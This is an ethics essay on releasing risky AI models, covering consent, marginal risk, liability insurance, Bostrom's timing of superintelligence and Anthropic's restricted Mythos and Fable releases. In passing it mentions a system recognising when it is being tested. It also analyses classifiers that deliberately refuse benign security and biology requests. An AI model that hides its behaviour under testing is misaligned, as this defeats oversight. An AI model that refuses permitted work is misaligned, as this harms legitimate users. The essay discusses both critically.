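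Equal protection can also conflict more generally with avoiding catastrophe, as Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, demonstrated in 1980. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough resources to protect two. If a planner fully protects two, exactly one will collapse. If each gets two-thirds of full protection, each has a one-in-three chance of collapsing. Assuming the buildings fail independently, there is a 30% chance that all three survive and a 26% chance that at least two collapse. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich object in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that Keeney's result assumed independent risks, when the risks in real catastrophes are often linked. Blanchet and colleagues find that a conflict remains when nobody knows how the risks are linked,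 because equal protection then makes the total loss more uncertain.

### Whether exposing someone to risk is a wrong

The non-comparative complaint still applies when everyone shares the risk. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still done something wrong. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) uses examples like this to argue that imposing a risk needs a justification even if no harm results. He cites Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though good enough reasons can override that right.

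If people have a claim only against being killed, releasing a model that exposes everyone to a shared one-in-a-million risk of death will most likely violate nobody's claim. If they also have a claim against being put in danger, the release violates eight billion claims, whatever happens later. The second account better explains why a drunk driver seems to wrong the people he endangers even if he hits nobody. But sober drivers, cooks and electricians also endanger people, so a claim against being put in danger needs many exceptions.

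Knutsson's discussion suggests where to draw some of these lines. Imposing a risk is worse when the people exposed haven't consented, when someone else benefits, and when the person deciding is the one who gains. The purpose matters too. A driver may take slightly more risk than usual to rush an injured stranger to hospital, but not to make somebody's pleasure more intense. By this standard, a company has a better excuse for releasing a model that helps to cure diseases than one that only entertains people. Most large AI models do both, and their makers can't know in advance how much good they will do.

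Traffic is a hard case for anyone who thinks the release wrongs each of us. If one bystander bore all the danger from ten average American car trips, their risk of death would be about one in a million, the same as from the AI model. Someone who considers each person's claim separately has to explain why the bystander may object to the model but not to the cars.

One good answer is that traffic risks are mutual. The bystander probably drives too, or at least buys food that arrives by lorry. Some legal scholars similarly argue that people should be liable, even without fault, for imposing far greater dangers on their victims than their victims impose on them. OpenAI's managers would endanger the public by releasing a model that could kill everyone, and the public doesn't expose them to any comparable danger. This gives each person a stronger complaint against the release than the bystander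 has against drivers, although the probability of harm is the same. But the risk is still small, so a large enough benefit to that person might answer the complaint.

### Asking eight billion people

Each taxi passenger could have agreed to the jump or refused it. Medical patients have a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the requirement of informed consent lets a single patient, with no medical training, veto some treatments. But Häggström reports Hansson's argument that this can't be extended to large projects, because hardly any project that affects many people could go ahead if everyone had a veto. With anything less than a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson denies that this is informed consent.

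Requiring everyone's consent would almost certainly block the release of any new model. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody would object is about 0.03%. In reality, thousands would object to almost anything, and small children could not consent at all. The same requirement would block every airport and every dam, so it can't be the right rule.

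Aaronson thinks critics ask too much of AI companies, since nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs permission to introduce the printing press, electric power or cars. This comparison is weak because nobody had good reason to think that the printing press might kill everyone. Aaronson also asks by what right anyone would take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. This objection is stronger, because people who would gain from AI haven't agreed to a ban. Bostrom has compared their position with that of a dying patient who needs dangerous surgery.

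Häggström proposes democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and thinks neither condition has been met. This idea has some organised support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

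A majority can't simply waive other people's non-comparative claims. Germany's constitutional court struck down the law on hijacked aircraft even though parliament had passed it. But voters who supported that law could expect other people to be on the plane. Voters who approve a shared risk accept the same danger they impose on everyone else, so their decision has more authority than most votes to endanger people.

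It has less authority abroad. Americans make up about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill, yet their government has the most direct power over the leading companies. Häggström therefore wants binding international agreements to follow American regulation quickly. Those agreements would represent more of the people at risk, although governments that don't hold free elections could hardly claim to speak for their citizens.

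### If another company would release it anyway

AI companies often reply that holding back would achieve little, since their rivals would carry on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to stop training a model if its capabilities outpaced the company's safety measures. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in the policy that if responsible developers stopped, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the others would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without regulation.

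In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's honesty but objects that a release now depends on the company's own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. A later version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that such frameworks are voluntary and differ in their risk thresholds and in what companies promise to do when a threshold is reached.

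A closely related idea is marginal risk, which Ziosi and colleagues define as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, applies it to models that anyone can download. If such a model only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools, releasing it adds little risk. The framework therefore recommends light checks for models much less capable than the best closed models, and the most intensive checks for any that are more capable.

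This is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal gains little from a second copy of the same tool. It is less convincing when the model itself might escape human control. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company holds back, the risk falls to 7.8%. The other four releases therefore do little to excuse that company's release, which adds nearly the full two percentage points.

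But if all five models share one hidden flaw, so that either all are deadly or none is, one company's decision not to release doesn't reduce the risk. The marginal-risk argument then holds for each company, and all five can use it to justify a 2% chance of killing everyone. Removing the danger would require all five to stop, so their argument for releasing also supports regulating all of them.

The argument about setting the pace goes further, implying that a careful company's release can make the world safer. That would be true if customers chose a model with a 2% risk instead of a rival's with a 3% risk, and the rival then withdrew its model. If both stay on the market, the total risk rises to nearly 5%. A careful company could still help by discovering safety methods that others adopt, but it would have to show that the benefit outweighs the risk it adds and any pressure it puts on rivals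 to hurry.

One of Häggström's explanations for the companies' behaviour is the reasoning "if we don't do it, then someone else will", but he stresses that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. He thinks this reasoning, combined with short-term commercial incentives, resembles always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but when they all defect, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

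The people at risk can also cite the German court, which refused to accept that the state could shoot down passengers because they were about to die anyway. Likewise, if a company puts a woman in danger, she has a complaint against it even if four others do the same, because a non-comparative claim doesn't weaken when more people violate it. Each company can answer that she would be no safer without it. That may reduce how much harm it has done her, but it doesn't settle whether the company had the right to put her at risk.

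Comparing each model with the latest competition also lets the total risk grow unnoticed, a worry that Ziosi and colleagues mention as the "boiling frog" effect. If every new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can reach nearly eleven times its starting level after twenty-five steps, even though no company has exceeded its limit. European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, under which a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. That works well for trains, which were already fairly safe when regulators began making the comparison.

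### Losses too large to pay

Making companies pay for the harm they cause could give them a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, its owners would lose no more money if the disaster were larger. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a partial solution modeled on the liability rules for nuclear power. Only the developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophic losses, whether or not they were at fault. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure it.

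Trout argues that companies can never pay more than they own, so a cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would make them pay more than they do now, even though a cap seems lenient. Raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably just make companies do less, without making them more careful. At about $8 million per life, a figure that US environmental regulators have used, $200 billion would cover 25,000 deaths.

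Insurance also makes developers pay a premium before anything goes wrong. The company that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest, but it still has to pay. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. Scholars disagree about how well insurers do this in other industries, where they compete for customers who can leave. Trout thinks competition would be less of a problem in AI because insurers would have to pool their money and developers would have to buy cover.

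Insurers can cover less when their customers could all suffer losses at the same time. Fire insurance works because a thousand households pay premiums and only a few houses burn down each year. If all thousand houses burned down at once, the premiums would not cover the loss. Trout proposes that governments support private insurers when risks are this large, but a government can't pay either if the catastrophe destroys it. However, Trout's scheme also includes events that could easily have caused catastrophic losses, so a near miss could trigger liability while courts still exist.

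People can be compensated for extinction only in advance. Eight billion lives at $8 million each come to $64 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them has an expected cost of $64 billion, or $8 per person. Endörfer objected to advance payments because Jeb would lose his arm and get almost nothing. That objection is weaker here because nobody would be in Jeb's position after an extinction. A company that had to pay $64 billion before a release would also save half of it by halving the risk, assuming anyone could measure the risk that well. But a person who thought $8 was too little couldn't avoid the danger by refusing the money.

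## Delaying superintelligence while people die of other causes

Slow progress in AI may be a greater threat to someone with a fatal illness than a dangerous release. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could find cures for these diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, she has some months to live and a small chance of dying each day. Surgery might kill her at once, but if it works she gains many years. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since a player who puts the gun down is safe.

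The comparison with heart surgery is fair in one respect, because people do die during a delay. It is less fair because a heart patient risks only her own life, whereas launching superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people at once, many of them in good health.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work and writes that his results don't by themselves support any policy.

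### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the problem is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that living people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence put an end to ageing, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching then raises life expectancy if

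(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) · 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

These limits count a year of life in the distant future as heavily as next year. Few people think that way. As Bostrom notes, hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. He allows for this in later models by making extra years worth less to someone who already has many, and by discounting the future at 3% a year. He also considers the possibility that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Putting those values into the launch-or-never rule gives very different limits:

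| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, extra years worth less and less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, and life is twice as good | 72% |
| A gain of 20 years | 33% |
| A gain of 20 years, and life is twice as good | 67% |

The discount matters so much because it shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, but 40 years only to about 18. Even so, every limit in the table is far above the 2% that Aaronson named and Häggström found alarming.

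### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, since safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, each person has a constant 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, and the risk from the launch falls by a fixed proportion every year. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls. Suppose the risk is 50% today and a tenth of it disappears each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The formula gives (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105), or 19%, and the risk takes a little over nine years to fall that far. After that, another year of safety work would protect people less than another year of ordinary deaths would cost them.

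A yearly death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is about three times the share of humanity that actually dies in a year. Most people die late in life, so the assumption puts too many deaths early and makes waiting look worse. With a rate of 0.8%, the best wait in the same example would be about 19 years. The right rate probably lies between 0.8% and 2.5%, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

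The best delay is shortest when safety research moves either very fast or very slowly, because fast research is finished early and slow research adds little safety for the time spent waiting. Bostrom expects research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months once researchers have the actual system to study, then fast for another year or so, and then more slowly. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for a few months or a few years between building the system and deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some scenarios he would speed up the earlier stages to reach the pause sooner.

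Safety tests could shorten or lengthen the pause. Suppose a developer considers seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. The developer then runs a test that the system has a probability of failing equal to its risk. A single pass would lower the average risk to about 20%. But a pass would mean much less if, as Häggström warned, the system could recognise when it was being tested.

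A badly designed pause could itself do harm. It might drive the work into secret or military programmes, or come so early that people would ignore the next warning. Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent.

### The old and the young

An average of 40 years conceals a conflict. Suppose success would add 20 years to everybody's life. Someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of at most 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Someone with eight years left should accept up to 1 − 8/28, or about 71%. If success meant 1,400 years, the two would nearly agree that a launch was worth the risk, but they would still disagree about the date. The last column of this table applies the timing formula to the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year and 1,400 years of life after success:

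| Years left without a launch | Limit with a 20-year gain | Limit with 1,400 years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 96% | 13 years |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 9 years |
| 8 | 71% | 99% | None |

The older person has roughly an 80% chance of dying before superintelligence arrives if the younger one sets the date. If the older person sets it, the younger one faces a 50% risk, which waiting longer would have reduced to 13%.

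A contractualist could compare their complaints. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to each person's life, and the choice is between launching now and never launching. At 50% risk, the older person gains six years on average and the younger one loses 20. At 30%, the older person gains almost 12 years and the younger one loses four. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of about 37%. A contractualist would set the limit there if these were the only two people to consider and missing a benefit was treated like suffering a loss.

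People may also want to delay or hurry the launch for each other's sake. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren, while they may want to hurry for her. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. He also raises the possibility that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, which would give them good reason to postpone the launch for decades. By then, their successors would be the same age and have the same reason to postpone it.

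### Who is worse off

Many philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and the sick can't wait for a safer launch. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, because the difference in age only partly offsets their lower life expectancy.

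His conclusion also depends on treating old people as worse off than young ones, which is true if one counts the years they have left rather than the years they have already had. Bostrom argues against counting years already lived by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give it to the 10-year-old merely for having lived less so far, since both face the same short life.

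That example suggests counting the whole lifespan. Bostrom estimates that in rich countries, people now around 80 will probably have the shortest lives of any age group, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and older people have already lived longer. So this measure also gives extra weight to the old, which favors an early launch.

Bostrom also argues against the view that a life is largely complete by about 70, so that later years add little. This view would favour a much later launch, since the young would risk losing the years that matter and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom replies that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two-thirds of the patients over 80 in one hospital study would give up no more than a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

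The full-cup view is non-comparative, because how much a person has missed doesn't depend on how long anyone else lives. Bostrom contrasts it with the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, on which someone who dies young has had less than the normal share of life. That complaint is comparative, so if people normally lived to 500, anyone who died at 90 would have the same complaint.

Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without a launch, which leaves out those whom a failed launch would make worst off. A girl killed at five by a failed launch would have had a far shorter life than a man who dies at 80 while waiting for a cure. A prioritarian who cares most about the people who end up with least could therefore give her loss more weight than his and favour waiting. Children would also die of disease during a delay, but only a failed launch would kill all of them.

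### A year's delay

At 170,000 deaths a day, a year costs about 62 million lives, or 0.8% of humanity. Let *p* be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and *q* the lower risk a year from now. A launch today kills a share *p* of the population on average. Waiting loses 0.8% first and then, on average, a share *q* of those who are left. If only deaths count, the wait is worthwhile when

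*p* − *q* > 0.008 · (1 − *q*).

To justify a year's delay, safety work therefore has to lower the shared risk by slightly less than 0.8 percentage points. From a starting risk of 20%, a fall to 19.3% would be enough. If the risk is only 1%, the work would have to remove more than three-quarters of it. If the risk is already below 0.8%, no amount of progress would justify waiting a year.

The main assumption in this calculation, that a successful launch would stop every death at once, is false. Bostrom's own figure of a 1,400-year life expectancy implies an annual death rate of 0.07%, or almost six million deaths a year. New treatments also need trials, factories and doctors, as Bostrom mentions when discussing AI systems slightly weaker than superintelligence.

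Such a lag affects who dies because of a delay more than how many die. Suppose cures reach people five years after a launch. If the launch is postponed by a year, about 62 million people still die because of the delay, but they die between five and six years from now. A patient in a hospice today would die in either case. Most of those who stand to lose from the delay are statistical persons, and many of them still feel well.

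The calculation also assumes that medicine would make no progress during the year. Bostrom accepts that a much longer wait might be justified if researchers could find an effective treatment for ageing by other means. Existing AI could help them find it. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current systems could support years of innovation and growth even if work on more powerful ones stopped today.

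Counting lives rather than years makes the delay look worse if the gain from success would be small. If the gain is 20 years, someone who dies just before the launch misses about 20 years, while the average person loses 60 years in a catastrophe, the 40 they had left and the 20 they might have gained. When losses are counted in years, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

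### What a dying patient can claim

Life expectancies don't determine who has a complaint or what it is about. Suppose Maria will die of cancer within the year. Launching a superintelligence today would have a 10% chance of killing everybody and would otherwise cure her. In a year, the risk would be 5%. Tom is healthy and wants the company to wait. Each has a non-comparative claim. Maria's need for rescue would be just as great if nobody else were ill, and Tom's claim not to be put in danger doesn't depend on how many others share it.

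If death counts as 10, as before, Maria's ex ante complaint against the delay is 9, because a launch today gives her a 90% chance of a cure. Tom's complaint against launching today is 0.5, because waiting lowers his risk by five percentage points. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time must side with Maria, just as Curran sided with the ten patients, even though the delay would prevent 400 million expected deaths and allow about 60 million. Somebody would be in Maria's position tomorrow and every day after that, so on this view no delay could ever be justified, even one of an afternoon.

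One problem with this reasoning is that the cure doesn't exist. A hospital that has the medicine Maria needs and keeps it locked in a cupboard wrongs her, but a chemist who hasn't invented it yet doesn't. And if a launch today had only a 1% chance of producing a cure in time, her complaint would fall from 9 to 0.09, well below Tom's.

But her claim would grow stronger as the technology came closer. A company with a finished system in its data centre is more like the hospital with the locked cupboard than the chemist. This is awkward for Bostrom's proposal, because a pause at that stage is the most useful for safety and also the hardest to justify to people who are dying.

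The two complaints also differ in where the harm comes from. The company would cause Tom's death if it launched and the system killed him, whereas by waiting it would fail to prevent Maria's death from cancer. Most people think claims against being harmed are stronger than claims to be helped, but Bostrom's models weight both kinds of death equally. If each death that the launch caused counted as much as ten deaths that it failed to prevent, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.08 percentage points. With the multiplier of 500 from the riot case, a reduction of about one in 60,000 would be enough.

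A multiplier that large is hard to defend here, because Tom may also gain from the launch. He may one day have cancer himself, so he is more like a child who receives Frick's second vaccine than the innocent man in the riot case, who gets nothing in return for being hanged. Giving imposed harm extra weight seems most appropriate for people for whom the launch is a bad bet, such as the young when the expected gain is modest. In the earlier comparison between a person with 60 years left and one with eight, counting the younger person's loss double lowers the risk at which the two complaints balance from 37% to about 32%.

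Maria has a better argument against a government that forbids the launch than against a company that chooses to wait. The government prevents others from attempting a rescue, like someone who holds back a lifeguard. It can answer that this lifeguard would endanger everyone else on the beach, and that he has no right to put them at risk. The strength of this answer depends on how large the risk is and on whether the government holds him back briefly or permanently.

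### Killing most people to benefit the rest

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as merely the result of a calculation. He also thinks the models leave out what living people want, since many of them care about future generations. He predicts that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they wouldn't name 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, though it is hard to imagine many people choosing 95%. Finally, he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

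Bostrom has answered similar criticism in an online discussion of the paper. He thinks the restriction to living people could be one part of a more complicated ethical view and is worth studying separately, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth about ethics. He adds that he took the opposite approach in earlier work, and that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. This is a reasonable defence of the method but a weaker defence of how he presents the results, because he states without that qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

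A small concern for future people makes a large difference to how long people would wait before launching superintelligence. One participant in the discussion suggested asking how long they would wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, purely self-interested people in Bostrom's basic timing model would launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, and could expect to live another 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of those years, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

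The same participant raised a more troubling objection. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Launching could then increase average life expectancy even if it were certain to kill 97% of people and gave only the other 3% their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find such a launch monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about the future, a 97% chance of killing everybody is even worse, because the surviving 3% would be 240 million people, who could have descendants.

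Bostrom replied that the 97% limit shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He also thinks killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The reply about inequality identifies a real difference, because only a catastrophe with survivors gives its victims a comparative complaint. But the victims' non-comparative claim not to be killed is equally strong whether or not anyone survives. The reply about allowing technology to advance works better for a government that fails to stop a launch than for the company that carries it out, because the company's own action would kill people.

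### Waiting 60 to 90 days

A recent proposal from the AI industry involves much shorter waits than the nine years in the earlier example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, explains that he began as a biologist and moved into AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. He wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping or pausing it, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

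The legislation Amodei outlines would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

A wait of 60 days for each new model doesn't mean that superintelligence arrives 60 days later. Several models have to wait in turn, but research continues with the best older model in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the total effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They find that the 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day rule by 37. The cost in lives follows from the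 same assumptions as before, including the unrealistic one that a launch would end all deaths at once:

| Delay to superintelligence | Deaths during the delay | Cut in shared risk that would outweigh them |
|---|---|---|
| 37 days (14-day rule) | 6 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 126 days (60-day rule) | 21 million | 0.27 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 2 years | 124 million | 1.6 percentage points |

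In an earlier essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose two years would halve it, from 10% to 5%. That would prevent 400 million expected deaths, while about 120 million people would die of other causes during the delay. At the same steady pace, 126 days would lower the risk by about 1.1 percentage points, four times the minimum reduction needed in the table. If the starting risk is only 1%, the same proportional progress would lower it by 0.11 points, which isn't enough. The 60-day rule breaks even at a starting risk of a little over 2%, so on these assumptions anyone who thinks the danger is clearly greater than that should want at least this much delay.

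Most of Amodei's critics think he asks for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models will lead to a point of no return. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by at most 84 days, and he would rather the company gave up the project. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a law against AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

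A delay of many years could still save more lives than it loses. Ten years would mean roughly 600 million deaths, or nearly 8% of humanity, but the delay would save more people than that in expectation if it lowered the risk from 20% to 10%. A permanent ban is harder to justify to people who are dying, because it would deny them and everyone after them the benefits, however safe the technology became. In Bostrom's basic timing model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research hardly reduces it.

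Maria has a weaker complaint against Amodei's rule than against a general pause. The waiting period would restrict only the use of a new model to improve later ones, so her doctors and the scientists working on her disease could use it as soon as the company released it. She might lose the chance that superintelligence would have arrived four months earlier and in time to save her. A company that holds back the release itself burdens patients more directly. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models as well.

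A pause by one company may do little good or harm. If a rival reaches superintelligence on the same date it would have anyway, the dying lose nothing and everyone else faces much the same risk. Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its own head start, because the pause ends by itself once competitors catch up. But he puts the present lead at a few months at most. Amodei won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait without assurance that competitors will do the same. Häggström objects to this condition because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

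Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Fear of authoritarian states would then no longer count against the pause. If he still opposed it, his reasons would have to be the benefits that people would miss and his confidence that the risk can be made small. Maria could agree with the reason about missed benefits, while Tom would want to see the evidence that the risk can be made small.

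## Refusing some people access to a powerful AI model

A company can release a dangerous AI model to some people and refuse others, rather than releasing it to everyone or no one. Anthropic did this twice in 2026 with models that are unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Refusals keep such a model away from a few people who would misuse it, but also from many who wouldn't.

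### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same ability, so the company gave access only to organisations that would use it to repair important software before similar models became common. These were eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, by which time the first group had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

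A week later the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with stronger safeguards. As Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. If they detect one related to hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

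Some of these refusals were mistakes, but many were deliberate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets the classifiers to block some requests "that we know are likely benign", because a filter that passes only what looks clearly safe will miss fewer real attacks. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for earlier models. At first it blocked almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

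### How much danger the refusals avert

Outside tests confirm that Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected one.

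Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch is less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding them. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more on looking for them. When Mythos examined curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

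Cheaper models may also have caught up quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a Prague company used a much smaller model with better supporting software to reproduce the few hacking abilities that outsiders could verify.

Refused users have a stronger complaint if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, because turning away an honest researcher then protects hardly anyone. The evidence supports refusing help with exploits more than refusing help with finding flaws, and Anthropic later moved in that direction. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, announces that the public model may now look for flaws but still may not develop exploits. The company expected this and other changes to cut interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session.

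### Who bore the cost

Anthropic's decision to limit access in April disadvantaged the organisations it left out. A hospital with an overworked computer department had to keep defending itself with weaker tools. It did gain some protection, because a partner that repairs a web browser protects everyone who uses it, but those repairs don't fix software that the hospital wrote for itself.

After June the burden also fell on individuals. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Matt Suiche, a security specialist, complaining that just asking Fable to write secure code led to a downgrade to a weaker model. Anthropic lists secure coding among the harmless uses that its classifiers should allow, so by its own standard this was an error. In biology, an August update cut the number of downgrades by about 85%. People with questions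 about their blood tests benefited most, while virologists and drug designers still couldn't use Fable for much of their work.

### Fifty thousand innocent people

Nearly everyone a filter refuses may be innocent. Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and a filter stops 90 of the malicious users and 0.5% of the others. The filter would then refuse about 50,000 innocent people.

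| | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent users | About 50,000 | About 9,950,000 |
| Malicious users | 90 | 10 |

The filter is fairly accurate, since it refuses nine in ten malicious users and only one in 200 innocent ones. But 99.8% of the people it refuses are innocent, because there are about 100,000 innocent users for each malicious one.

The filter could still be well worth having. Suppose that without it, the malicious users have a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 80,000 people somewhere in the world, and that the filter cuts this chance to 0.1%. It then prevents 720 expected deaths and turns away 50,000 innocent people, and most people would accept turning away 69 innocent people for each expected death prevented.

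An ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one at a time would disagree, as in the case of Bob Johnson's leg. The benefit is spread over eight billion people, and for someone with 40 years left it is worth about two minutes of life. That is less than the afternoon of work that a refused researcher loses. This seems a good reason not to use that method here.

The 50,000 refusals are also unlikely to be random. Suppose 20,000 of the innocent users are security researchers, and the filter refuses 80% of them because their requests look like an attacker's. They account for 16,000 of the refusals, while everyone else has about a 0.3% chance of being refused. The researchers resemble the children whom Frick's third vaccine could not protect, because in both cases anyone can predict which group will lose out.

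### Being refused when others get in

The researchers' most obvious complaint is comparative, since they are as innocent as the users the filter admits. The organisations that Anthropic left out in April could make the same complaint. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and a rival bank with as many customers could ask why it had to wait.

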